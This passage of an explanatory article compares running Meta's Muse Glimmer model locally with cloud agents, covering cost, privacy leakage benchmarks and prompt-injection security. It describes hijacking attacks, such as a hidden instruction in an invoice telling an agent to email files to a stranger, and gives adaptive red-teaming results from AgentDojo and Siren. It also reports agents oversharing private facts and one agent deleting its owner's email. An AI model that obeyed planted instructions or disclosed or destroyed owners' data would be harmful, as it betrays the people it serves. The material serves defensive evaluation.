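Six tokens a second is roughly as fast as many people read, and it would be tolerable if the model answered immediately. Muse Glimmer always reasons at length first, and users can reduce the reasoning but not switch it off. When Morishige asked it to describe Japan's capital in at most 50 characters, it used 1,028 tokens and took 90 seconds to produce a 21-character reply. At six tokens a second, that would take nearly three minutes. Tokens per second are a poor guide to how long a person will wait. On the same machine, Gemma produced tokens more slowly than Muse Glimmer but finished a set of four questions in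 42 seconds, compared with Muse Glimmer's 203, because it didn't reason first. All the answers were correct.

### When the machine pays for itself

Cloud services charge per token, with one price for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes. Many offer a third, much lower price for text the model has read before. The lower price matters a great deal for agents, because the agent software sends the whole text so far back to the model at every step, and most of it is unchanged from the previous step.

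Hosting companies charge a median of $0.30 per million new input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for Muse Glimmer, according to Artificial Analysis' price page, *Muse Glimmer*. DeepInfra, one of the hosts, lists the same two prices on its page, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, and charges $0.04 per million repeated input tokens. Artificial Analysis assumes a mix of 70 per cent repeated input, 20 per cent new input and 10 per cent output. At DeepInfra's prices, a million tokens in that mix cost 0.7 × $0.04 + 0.2 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $1.20, or about $0.21.

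Meta's own Muse Spark 1.1 is a stronger cloud model to compare against. *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives its prices per million tokens as $1.25 for input, $0.15 for repeated input and $4.25 for output, or $0.78 overall in the same mix.

The hardware is expensive and has become more so. Athow (2026) reported in *The cheapest RTX 5090 PC this Black Friday is somehow $8,299* that the cheapest complete PC with an RTX 5090 cost $8,299 on Black Friday. Electricity adds little, about $0.04 per million tokens if the PC draws 600 watts while it works and power costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. Writing 100,000 of those tokens takes about 7 minutes at Meta's top speed. Reading 200,000 new ones takes another 17 minutes at the speed AtomicChat measured, and the repeated text is already in working memory. The PC therefore runs for 24 minutes and uses 0.24 kilowatt-hours.

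The buyer breaks even when the savings per token have added up to the price of the machine:

break-even tokens = hardware price ÷ (cloud price per token − electricity cost per token)

Against a hosted copy of Muse Glimmer, this gives $8,299 ÷ ($0.21 − $0.04), or about 49 billion tokens. How long that takes depends on how much the agent does. A light user might use a million tokens a day, and an always-on agent 30 million. A million tokens is about one substantial task, since tasks in Artificial Analysis' test suite cost a hosted Muse Glimmer $0.21 each on average, the price of a million tokens.

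| Cloud alternative | Price per million tokens | Break-even | Light user | Always-on agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted Muse Glimmer | $0.21 | 49 billion tokens | 134 years | 4.5 years |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | $0.78 | 11 billion tokens | 31 years | 1 year |

The light user will never recover the money spent on the PC under any plausible assumptions. Their hosted bill is only about $77 a year. Even with free electricity, they would need to use about 40 billion tokens to break even against the hosted copy. With an older machine bought for $2,000, breaking even would take 32 years. If the PC draws 100 watts when idle and stays on so that the agent is always available, the idle electricity alone costs 43 cents a day, twice the hosted bill.

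How soon a home machine running an always-on agent pays for itself depends on which cloud service it replaces. Replacing Muse Spark pays off in about a year if Muse Glimmer can do the same work. Replacing a hosted Muse Glimmer takes longer to pay off than many people keep a graphics card, and longer still if the host charges less than the median price. Doubleword's page, also titled *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists $0.11 per million input tokens and $0.32 per million output tokens. For work that can wait up to 24 hours, it charges $0.05 and $0.15, or about $0.06 per million tokens in the same mix. At AtomicChat's slower speeds, electricity alone would cost $0.07 per million tokens on a home machine, so the machine would never pay for itself against that price.

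Hosting companies can charge so little because their machines serve many customers at once, and each reading of the weights produces a token for every customer. A business with enough work can do the same. LMSYS reports up to 1,452 tokens a second in total from one RTX 5090 serving several requests together. At that rate, the PC would produce about 125 million output tokens a day, worth $150 at the median hosted price, and would pay for itself in about eight weeks. Against Doubleword's 24-hour price, which is probably the fairer comparison for bulk work, it would take about 17 months. Both estimates leave out idle time, the time spent reading input, and the wages of whoever maintains the system.

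The worry that Reuters described is therefore a good reason to consider open-weight models but usually a weak reason to run them locally. It is also not a particularly strong reason to choose Muse Glimmer, which Artificial Analysis considers somewhat expensive for its size. Willison (2026) suggested that DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which has 304 billion parameters, might be the best value. It costs $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output, so a business can rent a model ten times the size of Muse Glimmer for less than Muse Glimmer's median price.

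### What failed work costs

The one-year figure for replacing Muse Spark holds only if the two models succeed equally often, and they probably don't. On the composite index that Artificial Analysis used in August, Muse Glimmer scored 35 and Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57. An index score is not a success rate, but a gap that large suggests that the small model will fail at a fair number of tasks the large one can do.

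A few extra failures can cancel the saving from running an agent locally. Suppose someone takes ten minutes to notice and repair a failed task, and their time costs $30 an hour. Each failure then costs $5. If a task uses a million tokens with either model, running Muse Glimmer locally saves $0.74 compared with Muse Spark. About one extra failure in every seven tasks would therefore cancel the saving, leaving nothing to put toward the price of the machine.

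Quantisation is the only reason the local model performs worse than a hosted copy of the same model. If Meta's 1 per cent figure for this loss meant one more failure in a hundred tasks, fixing that failure would cost $5 of the $17 saved.

Failures that nobody notices can cost much more, for example when an agent invents a supplier's bank details instead of stopping to ask. In Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, Muse Glimmer had a hallucination rate of 82 per cent, against 49 for Qwen3.6-27B. This means that when Muse Glimmer did not know the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of admitting it, not that 82 per cent of all its answers were false.

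Local users also have to deal with failures that a hosting company would normally catch. Meta warns that a request that runs out of working context produces no answer and no error message. Morishige found that a standard setting meant to force the model to use a tool had no effect in one popular program. The model ran for 40 seconds and returned neither a tool call nor an error.

On easy work, a local model may fail so rarely that its mistakes cost almost nothing. Muse Glimmer answered all four of Morishige's Japanese questions, made all five tool calls correctly and repaired a small program with five failing tests. Qwen and Gemma did too, and Morishige concluded that the tasks were too easy to separate the models. Sorting invoices by month is perhaps closer to these tasks than to the professional work on which Muse Glimmer did badly. A business could reasonably give routine jobs to the small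 model and pay for a stronger one when a mistake would be expensive.

### People who own the hardware and people who can't afford it

For someone who already has a suitable computer for games, video editing or programming, the hardware price in the formula is close to zero, so local use saves money from the first day. Compared with a hosted copy, a light user would save only about $62 a year, while an always-on agent would save about $1,900. The always-on agent would save about $8,100 a year compared with Muse Spark, if the small model were good enough. The owner gives up the chance to sell the card, which is now worth a good deal. For someone who needs a new computer anyway, the relevant hardware cost is only the extra price of one that can run the model.

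That extra cost rose sharply after Muse Glimmer's release. On 30 July, *Nvidia's fastest graphics cards get US price increase at Best Buy, Amazon* (Khullar, 2026) put the RTX 5090 at more than $4,300. By mid-November, the cheapest one at Newegg was $6,599, over three times the official launch price, according to *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* (Tom's Hardware). In the summer, Windows Central (2026) found a complete HP computer with the same card for $4,389.99. At that price, the computer breaks even against a hosted copy at about 26 billion tokens, roughly half the November figure.

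Cheaper cards have also risen in price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that prices across graphics cards rose 35 per cent in three months. TechSpot tracks the lowest in-stock price for each card in ten countries, so many buyers pay more than its figures suggest.

Notebookcheck's *Meta Muse Glimmer runs offline on one GPU* lists the older RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, which have 24 gigabytes of memory, among the cards that can run the model, but rules out mid-range cards with 12. Owners of smaller cards can move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory, but it then runs noticeably slower. Most people with an ordinary laptop, including the Irish Times columnist, cannot run it at a useful speed. They can rent Muse Glimmer for a few dollars a month, but then their messages and files go to the hosting company.

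## Whether running an agent locally keeps data private

Hugging Face recommended Muse Glimmer for "privacy-aware applications" such as personal assistants. But people mean at least three things when they call an agent private: that the data stays on the device, that the company behind the model cannot see it, or that it reaches only people who ought to have it.

An agent can be private in one of these ways and not in another. When someone rents Muse Glimmer from a hosting company, their data leaves the device, but Meta can't see it. When a local agent mentions its owner's diagnosis in an email to her landlord, it sends nothing to Meta but gives the landlord medical information he had no reason to know.

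Running the model locally keeps the data from Meta, because the weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection. The data stays on the device only as long as the agent uses nothing online. Running locally also does not make the agent less likely to reveal private information to other people.

### Where data leaves the machine

Suppose a woman has a scanned hospital letter on her computer. It gives the date of a heart scan, her diagnosis and the medicines she takes. She can't make the date, so she asks an agent that combines OpenClaw with Muse Glimmer to arrange another. OpenClaw's instructions to the model, which *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces in outline, list tools for reading files, searching the web, operating a browser, sending messages and searching a memory of earlier work. Her request might involve these steps:

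| Step | What leaves the machine | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| She sends the request from her phone through a chat app | The request and the agent's reply | The chat company, which can read them unless the app encrypts them end to end |
| The model reads the letter | Nothing if the model runs locally; otherwise the whole letter | The hosting company |
| The agent looks up the clinic | The search query and the computer's internet address | The search company and any website the agent opens |
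| The agent checks her calendar | Nothing if the calendar is a file on the computer; otherwise the new appointment | The calendar provider |
| The agent emails the clinic | Whatever the model wrote | Both email providers and the clinic |
| The agent saves a note to its memory | Nothing, unless the folder copies itself to online storage | The storage company |

Switching from a cloud agent to a local one changes only who receives the text the model reads. That is still a large privacy gain, because a cloud model's host receives the letter, the search results and any notes from memory, whereas the search company receives only a few words.

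One line in OpenClaw's settings determines whether the model processes an owner's data on her own computer. In the setup on the model card, the line contains 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself. In Hugging Face's instructions for a rented copy, it contains the address of a server in a data centre. NVIDIA also lets developers call a copy that it hosts. The agent looks the same to its owner in each case, so she would have to check the setting to know where her data went.

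The other disclosures depend on what the model writes. A search for the clinic's phone number reveals little, but a search that includes the name of her condition gives the search company her diagnosis. The clinic needs her name, the old date and some times that suit her, but not the reason she is busy that week.

She could switch off web search, email and the online calendar. The agent could still read the letter and draft a message, and unless an attacker stole the data, nothing would leave the machine until she sent it herself. But she would be doing much of the agent's work.

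### Contextual integrity

Meta based Muse Glimmer's privacy training on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, each social setting has norms about who may share what kind of information with whom, and on what terms, and sharing information in a way that breaks those norms violates privacy. For example, the norms of medicine allow a doctor to tell a specialist about a patient's heart condition, but not to tell the patient's employer.

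The theory explains why an agent should not aim for total secrecy, since one that refused to give the clinic a name could not move the appointment. It also covers the privacy of people who never chose to use the agent but whose information is in the user's inbox. Krištopaitytė (2026) raised a similar concern about the memory of Meta's own agent in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*. The theory is harder to apply where people disagree about the norms, such as whether a manager should know the reason for a day off.

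To teach Muse Glimmer these norms, Meta had Muse Spark write messages and carry out tasks under detailed privacy instructions. Meta discarded the attempts that shared something unnecessary, left out something necessary or failed the task. It then deleted the instructions from the remaining examples and trained Muse Glimmer on them, so that the smaller model would learn to behave this way without instructions. Finally, Meta used reinforcement learning to penalise oversharing and reward the model for sharing what a task required.

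### How the CIMemories benchmark works

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark Meta used to test the result. It measures how well a model that knows a great deal about someone chooses what to put in a message on their behalf.

The researchers invented ten people and used a language model to generate facts about each one, involving events such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity. The average profile has 147 facts, and they cover nine areas of life, including health, money, housing and law. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks that each involve a recipient, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan or negotiating a lease with a landlord.

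Mireshghallah and colleagues then had to decide which attributes belonged in which message. With up to 189 attributes and 49 tasks, each person could require more than 9,000 decisions, too many for human labellers, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5. It labelled every attribute-task pair ten times in each of three roles, as someone who guards their privacy closely, someone who weighs the costs and benefits, and someone who hardly worries about privacy. They kept a label only if all the answers agreed. In an average task, 6.7 attributes are necessary and 83.7 are inappropriate. The other 56 or so are open to dispute and don't count.

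The model under test receives the whole profile and one task, and writes the message. A second model lists the attributes that the message reveals, counting only those whose full value appears. The benchmark then calculates two scores:

violation = attributes revealed in at least one task where they were inappropriate ÷ attributes that were inappropriate in at least one task

coverage = the share of necessary attributes that a message includes, averaged over all tasks

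Both scores are needed, because a model that wrote nothing would have no violations and a model that pasted the whole profile into every message would have perfect coverage. (The original paper's name for coverage is "completeness".)

The violation score counts an attribute as leaked if the model reveals it even once. If a model mentions a diagnosis to the landlord in one message and withholds it in forty others, the diagnosis counts as leaked. This is sensible, since the landlord can't unlearn it, but it means that the score rises with use. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of leaking an attribute in each message, its chance of leaking it at least once in 40 messages is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33 per cent. GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40. It reached 25.1 per cent when GPT-5 attempted each task five times, because the model leaked different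 attributes on different attempts.

The leaks in the paper are often strange. In one message, a model told a university's financial aid office about a higher dose of blood-pressure medicine, and in another, a model told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. More often, a model chose the right area of life but failed to separate the details the recipient needed from those it shouldn't have had. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 81.7 per cent of the financial facts it needed and 14.3 per cent of those it shouldn't have had.

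### How Muse Glimmer scored

Meta ran the benchmark on Muse Glimmer and its two rivals. The last two columns below convert the scores into numbers of attributes, assuming that the profiles Meta used resemble those in the original paper and that nearly every attribute is inappropriate in some task.

| Model | Violation (lower is better) | Coverage (higher is better) | Attributes leaked at least once, of 147 | Necessary attributes included per message, of 6.7 |
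|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 12.1% | 53.0% | 18 | 3.6 |
| Muse Glimmer | 26.4% | 64.8% | 39 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 53.4% | 66.9% | 78 | 4.5 |

Each profile comes with about 46 usable tasks, so Muse Glimmer leaked nearly one new attribute per message on average. That is a high rate for a model that Meta trained specifically to avoid oversharing.

Muse Glimmer is clearly better than Qwen, with half the violations and almost the same coverage. The comparison with Gemma is less clear, because Gemma leaks less than half as much but also leaves out more of what the recipient needs. For medical or legal correspondence, Gemma's balance seems better, because a clinic can ask for a missing detail but a diagnosis can't be made private again once it has been shared. For arranging a dinner, the user may prefer the agent that gets it done in one message.

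Users can't easily avoid this trade-off by telling the model to be discreet. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried prompts of varying strictness on GPT-5, and every prompt that reduced violations also reduced coverage. Letting a model reason first was more promising. Of two versions of a Qwen model, the one that reasoned had fewer violations and almost the same coverage.

Muse Glimmer shows a similar pattern. Its violation score falls from 33.4 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 26.4 at the high setting in the table and 25.5 at the maximum, while coverage falls from 66.4 to 63.5. This matters particularly for local use, because someone with a slow computer has a good reason to turn the reasoning down, which makes the agent faster but also more likely to reveal private information.

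*Muse Glimmer 30B* also gives results for PrivacyLens, a test that is closer to an agent's work. In each of its 493 scenarios, the model receives a record of tool calls, such as searches of the user's email, and has to write a final message or post. At the high reasoning setting, 49.2 per cent of Muse Glimmer's helpful responses revealed at least one item that the model should have withheld. The figure was 59.6 per cent at both the lowest and the maximum settings, so more reasoning does not reliably reduce leaks. Meta published no PrivacyLens scores for Gemma or Qwen.

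There are reasons to treat all these numbers as approximate. Four of the CIMemories paper's seven authors are also core contributors to Muse Glimmer, so people who trained the model knew the test very well. Meta's benchmark results have also drawn suspicion before. Buntz (2026), in *Muse Spark put Meta back in the AI race*, recalled that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, had described the Llama 4 results as "fudged a little bit". But Meta published a result in which a rival model leaks less than half as much as its own, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to flatter its model.

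The scores also aren't directly comparable with those in the original paper. Meta used a different model as judge and averaged four runs, whereas the paper's main results count a leak if it occurs in any of five attempts. Muse Glimmer's 26.4 per cent therefore doesn't show that it leaks about as rarely as GPT-5, at 25.1 per cent. Muse Glimmer's score would probably be higher if Meta had counted leaks the same way.

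*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) raises two further objections to CIMemories. Many of the invented memories make sense only alongside others, and a large part of the published dataset has blank labels, which makes results hard to reproduce. Some of the blanks are presumably deliberate, since the CIMemories researchers left disputed pairs unlabelled. A more basic limitation is that the judgments GPT-5 agreed on across three roles may not match what people would want from their own agents.

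None of these scores depends on where the model runs. The same model writes the same kind of email on a home computer as in a data centre, so a fully local agent can disclose too much without sending Meta anything. The risk also grows as the agent becomes more useful. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more inappropriate attributes to GPT-5's memory, violations rose steadily and coverage stayed the same. Meta argues that people can safely give local agents deep access to their lives, but that access gives an agent more to leak.

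Better training could reduce the problem. In August the security expert Bruce Schneier highlighted a reinforcement-learning method that substantially reduced inappropriate disclosures with only 700 synthetic examples (Schneier, *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, 2026). *It Takes Two* (2026) tested the method on a small Qwen model, where it lowered violations only from about 26 to 21 per cent after 48 tasks. The paper's own method kept them below 5 per cent. That figure covers only violations, which a model can also reduce by sharing less of everything, but it suggests that a small model can be discreet.

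According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), further training on harmless-looking material can make a model worse at judging what to withhold. A model trained to be more helpful might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Anyone can retrain Muse Glimmer and publish the result, so Meta's privacy scores may not hold for modified versions.

For now, the most dependable protection is in the agent software. It can give the model only the files a task requires, and it can show the owner each message before sending it. Showing messages helps only if the owner reads them, which becomes less likely as the agent sends more.

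### What Meta's cloud agent offers instead

A cloud agent can't keep data on the device, but the company running it can try to make the data unreadable even to itself. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg promised a "fully private mode" for personal agents, in which neither Meta nor any other service provider could see a user's information or grant access to it. Meta would then have no readable data to give to a government.

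Zuckerberg compared this mode to WhatsApp's encryption, but an agent's data is harder to protect. WhatsApp's servers only pass on encrypted messages, and the phones at either end hold the keys. A model has to work on the actual words of the hospital letter, so the server must decrypt them.

Confidential computing is meant to solve this by decrypting data only inside a sealed part of the server. The user's agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Normally, the server's operator can read a virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the operator's software can read only encrypted data.

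The user also needs to know that the sealed machine is running the right program. When the machine starts, its processor calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The user's app checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved versions, and sends the letter only if both checks pass. This process is called remote attestation. Meta has used confidential computing in WhatsApp since 2025 to summarise unread messages.

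Muse, the agent Meta released in September, offers less than this. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine that holds the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). IT168's *Meta推出个人AI代理Muse* (2026) adds that these machines are in the cloud and that each contains a separate security agent, Sentinel, which stops Muse from reading passwords and payment details directly. Users choose which apps to connect, and Muse has to ask before it sends an email or makes a payment. But Chen's *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (2026) reported that Muse launched without its strongest protection, Confidential VM, which Meta planned for later in 2026.

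The protections at launch separate one user from another, and the agent from the user's passwords, but they don't prevent Meta from seeing the data. IT168 reported that users can opt out of having their interactions with Muse used to train AI models, an option that would make little sense if Meta could not read those interactions. Meta also promised not to share the interactions with its advertising systems, but this protects users less than if Meta were unable to see the data.

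Outsiders can test a local model quite easily by disconnecting the computer from the internet and seeing whether the model still works, or by recording what the computer sends. They can't do the same with Muse, because the processing happens inside Meta's data centres. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes at length how the agent works so that readers can judge how far to trust it. Sheasha is a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and outsiders can learn what to look for from a company account but can't use it to confirm that the account is true.

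Remote attestation would give users more evidence if Meta published the software behind each fingerprint or let independent auditors examine it, because a fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't reveal whether it copies data elsewhere. Users would also have to trust the hardware. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the kind of processor that remote attestation relies on, and Meta has physical access to its servers.

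If Meta delivers the private mode, its cloud agent could keep data from Meta almost as well as a local one. But the email to the clinic would still reveal just as much. The pledge about other service providers also can't cover those the agent deals with on the user's behalf, since the clinic has to read the email to answer it.

### Conversations with Meta AI and the data behind the model

*Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) called the company's emphasis on privacy a major shift for a business built on customer data. The shift doesn't extend to all of Meta's AI products. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, in most parts of the world to choose which posts and advertisements to show them. It said it would not use certain sensitive topics, including health, religion and politics, to target advertisements. Meta would still receive the hospital letter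 if someone pasted it into Meta AI.

Meta's promise to keep conversations away from its advertising systems applies to Muse, the agent. It may not cover people who use the Muse Spark model through the Meta AI app.

Running Muse Glimmer locally keeps new conversations from Meta, but it can't affect the data Meta used to make the model. The "information from Meta's products and services" mentioned in the model card could be public Instagram posts, conversations with Meta AI or something less personal. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes the basic training data as web documents, code, scientific material, multilingual text and images, up to 4 January 2026. It explains how Meta filtered the material for quality, duplicates and overlap with test questions, but describes no step for removing personal information.

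In 2025 Meta told Europeans that it would train its models on adults' public posts and comments and on their conversations with Meta AI, but not on private messages between friends and family. It also offered a form for objecting. Meta has not said whether it followed the same limits when training Muse Glimmer.

Meta also trained agents on the emails and calendars of invented people. This raises less concern, although Meta based some of these people on real writing. It gave a model passages of text from various sources, asked what sort of person might have written each one, and built a profile from the answer.

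Someone whose posts helped train Muse Glimmer gains no privacy when other people run it offline. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. If Muse Glimmer memorised someone's post, Meta could not remove it from the copies people already have. The quantised files alone had 136,783 downloads in one month.

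## The cybersecurity arguments for and against local agents

The leaks that CIMemories measures happen without an attacker. But an attacker may also try to take control of someone's agent, and an agent may destroy its owner's files by mistake. Releasing a model's weights could also make everyone else's computers more or less secure, since criminals and security teams can both download them. Press coverage tended to discuss these questions together as the safety of open or local AI, though they can have different answers. For example, a careful owner could run Muse Glimmer with little risk to their own files even if open weights helped criminals overall.

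### How an attacker can turn an agent against its owner

A language model receives one stream of text that combines its owner's request, the agent software's instructions and the contents of every email or web page it reads. Training teaches it to tell instructions from other material, but nothing guarantees that it will get this right. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "agent hijacking" when the instructions lead an agent to take harmful actions, and considers many current agents vulnerable to it.

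Suppose one of the small-business owner's invoices contains a hidden instruction for her agent to email the whole folder to a stranger. If the model treats the instruction as part of the invoice's text, nothing happens. If it treats the instruction as a request, it outputs the same kind of tool calls it would output for her, and the software carries them out. The attacker doesn't need to break into her computer, because the agent already has access to the folder and her email.

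Running the model at home does not prevent this, since the invoice comes from outside in either case, and it can make the consequences worse. A cloud agent usually reaches only the accounts and files its owner has connected. A local agent that can run commands can open anything its owner's user account can open, which on many computers includes tax returns, saved passwords and an employer's documents. OpenClaw gives the model tools for running commands, browsing the web and sending messages, so a hijacked agent could find a private file and send it elsewhere.

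One security advantage of local agents is that their owners' data is spread across many separate computers. A thief who broke into a cloud provider could take many people's data at once, while hijacking one home agent yields only one household's files. But an attacker can also download Muse Glimmer's weights and refine an attack in private until it works. With a closed model, the failed attempts pass through the company's servers, where staff may notice them and block the account.

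### How Meta tested resistance to hijacking

Meta used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives a model ordinary tasks while an attacker tries to redirect it. The tasks are set in a simulated bank, travel-booking service, office and online shop. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes 949 scenarios that combine 97 ordinary tasks with 35 malicious ones, such as making an unauthorised payment or stealing data.

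AgentDojo originally used fixed attack texts, which a model can learn to recognise without becoming any harder to fool with new ones. Siren, Meta's workbench for research on prompt injection, replaces them with a second language model that writes attacks to suit each scenario. In the Muse Glimmer tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 received a malicious goal and wrote an attack, which Siren placed in the material that Muse Glimmer's tools returned. Claude then revised the attack based on Muse Glimmer's response, for up to six rounds or until one succeeded. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April, found that attacks written this way worked better than all the fixed ones.

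Simple rules, not another model's judgement, then determined whether the malicious act had happened and whether the model had completed its ordinary task. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the malicious act happened. Utility is the share in which the model completed its ordinary task despite the attack. As with CIMemories, a good score on one measure means little without a good score on the other.

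| Model | Attack success (lower is better) | Utility (higher is better) | Successful attacks, of 949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 25.6% | 90.8% | 243 |
| Muse Glimmer | 28.4% | 94.2% | 270 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.3% | 92.7% | 382 |

Muse Glimmer is clearly harder to hijack than Qwen and about as hard to hijack as Gemma. If the scenarios were independent, each attack success rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so Gemma's lead could be due to chance. Muse Glimmer also completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks.

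Cloud models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did far better on the same kind of test. In April Meta measured how often attacks succeeded in one attempt and in five, with up to six rounds per attempt.

| Model | Success in one attempt | At least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 11.7% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

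Meta labels Muse Glimmer's 28.4 per cent attack success rate "ASR@5", so it probably also covers five attempts. If so, Muse Glimmer was slightly harder to hijack than the first Muse Spark, but attacks on it succeeded about forty times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta soon improved its cloud model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), a single attempt against the new version succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is therefore at most 3.5 per cent, about an eighth of the figure for Muse Glimmer. People who used Muse Spark in Meta's app got the improvement when Meta replaced the old version, but someone who runs a downloaded model keeps its weaknesses until they install a better one.

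Meta trained Muse Glimmer to resist injection much as it trained it to protect privacy. Muse Spark produced practice runs that contained attacks, and Meta discarded those in which the agent obeyed the attacker, refused a legitimate request or failed to finish the task. Reinforcement learning then penalised the model for following an attacker's instructions. It rewarded the model for finishing the task and for noting in its reasoning that some of the material was untrusted.

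Longer reasoning does little to prevent hijacking. The attack success rate was 29.9 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting and 27.8 per cent at the maximum, so someone with a slow computer loses little protection by turning the reasoning down. The agent software may matter more. Meta's practice data enclosed outside material in markers that labelled it as untrusted, and the same model may be easier to hijack in software that omits such labels.

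### From a test score to everyday use

If an owner's agent met three independent attacks, each with a 28.4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − (1 − 0.284)^3 = 1 − 0.367 = 0.633, or about 63 per cent

The 28.4 per cent figure probably already allows for five attempts, so this would be the risk from three separate campaigns, not three malicious emails.

But repeated attacks are rarely independent. Some scenarios are easy for an attacker and others nearly impossible, so an attack that has failed once will probably fail again. Attacks on the first Muse Spark succeeded 11.7 per cent of the time, which would have risen to 46 per cent over five independent attempts, but Meta measured 33.2 per cent. In the extreme case, attacks would always succeed in the same 28.4 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest, and repeating them would not raise the risk.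 The 63 per cent figure is therefore more realistic for three unrelated attacks than for one attacker repeating the same attack.

The success rate also depends heavily on what the agent can do. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) compares two of Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, an attacker failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface that gave it more freedom, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6 per cent over 200 attempts. Meta's AgentDojo test of the same model gave 0.2 per cent for a single attempt. WorkOS sells access-control software, so it benefits if customers believe that an agent's surroundings matter more than its model, but Anthropic's figures support the point. A Muse Glimmer agent that operates a browser could be much easier or harder to hijack than the 28.4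 per cent figure suggests.

Every AgentDojo scenario contains an attack, whereas most emails don't. Suppose an agent reads 50 messages a day and one message in 10,000 contains an attack as good as Siren's. The agent would receive about two such attacks a year, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 per cent. At one message in a million, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent. The real frequency is uncertain, and it will probably rise if agents become common enough to be worth attacking.

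Owners can't rely on noticing an attack afterwards. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user finding out. They succeeded against every model. Meta gives an example in which an agent searched the web and answered a question about a medicine. A user who checked the answer would have found it correct, but the agent also recommended a website that the attacker had chosen.

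### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

No model resists every attack, so much of an owner's protection has to come from the software around the model. Meta advises developers who build on Muse Spark 1.1 to let the agent use only approved tools and to isolate its workspace, and both measures also suit Muse Glimmer.

Permissions determine what the agent can do. To sort invoices, the small-business owner's agent only needs to read one folder and move files within it. If the software also lets it email only people already in her contacts, the malicious invoice can't make it send the folder to a stranger. The software itself needs to enforce these limits. OpenClaw's written instructions against bypassing safeguards are just more text in the model's input, and a successful attack may override them.

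Software that requires confirmation asks the owner before it makes a payment, deletes something or sends a message. This works even after an attacker has fooled the model, as long as the request shows the actual recipient and files rather than the model's summary of them. But people get used to clicking "yes". Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reported that Meta's executives were aware of this risk, and that Muse therefore asks only about more sensitive actions. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel, the separate security agent, decides whether to allow it, block it or ask the user. Users can let Muse read from a service without letting it change anything, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Muse Glimmer comes with nothing like Sentinel, so people who download it depend on their agent software for similar controls.

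Isolation means running the agent somewhere with little to steal or break, such as a virtual machine or a spare computer, and copying in only the files it needs. This removes the main extra danger of a local agent, which is its access to everything else on the owner's computer. But it doesn't protect accounts the owner connects, so someone who hijacks the agent can still send messages in her name if it has access to her email.

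Each of these protections makes the agent less useful. An agent limited to one folder, with no internet connection and a confirmation prompt, is hard to abuse, but it can't do the round-the-clock work that Zuckerberg describes. One compromise is to run two agents: one that reads the web but can't access private files, and another that handles private files but can't contact anyone.

### Damage by mistake

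Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. Summer Yue, a Meta researcher and the contact person for the company's April safety report, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it deleted her data. Axios noted that her account of the incident on X went viral. Her case suggests that expertise is not enough to prevent such accidents. But one case can't show how common they are, and because OpenClaw works with many models, this one is not evidence about Muse Glimmer in particular.

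Even a very low error rate can cause trouble because agents take so many steps. Suppose an agent makes one harmful mistake in every 10,000 steps and needs 50 steps per task. An owner who gives it ten tasks a day should expect a harmful mistake about every 20 days.

Software that searches incoming text for attacks doesn't prevent accidents, because they involve no attack. Permissions, confirmation and isolation help against accidents as well as attacks. Backups do too, though they are less useful against theft, because the thief still has the file after the owner restores it. OpenClaw instructs the model to commit its changes after editing, which saves a version the owner can return to, but this covers only the agent's working folder.

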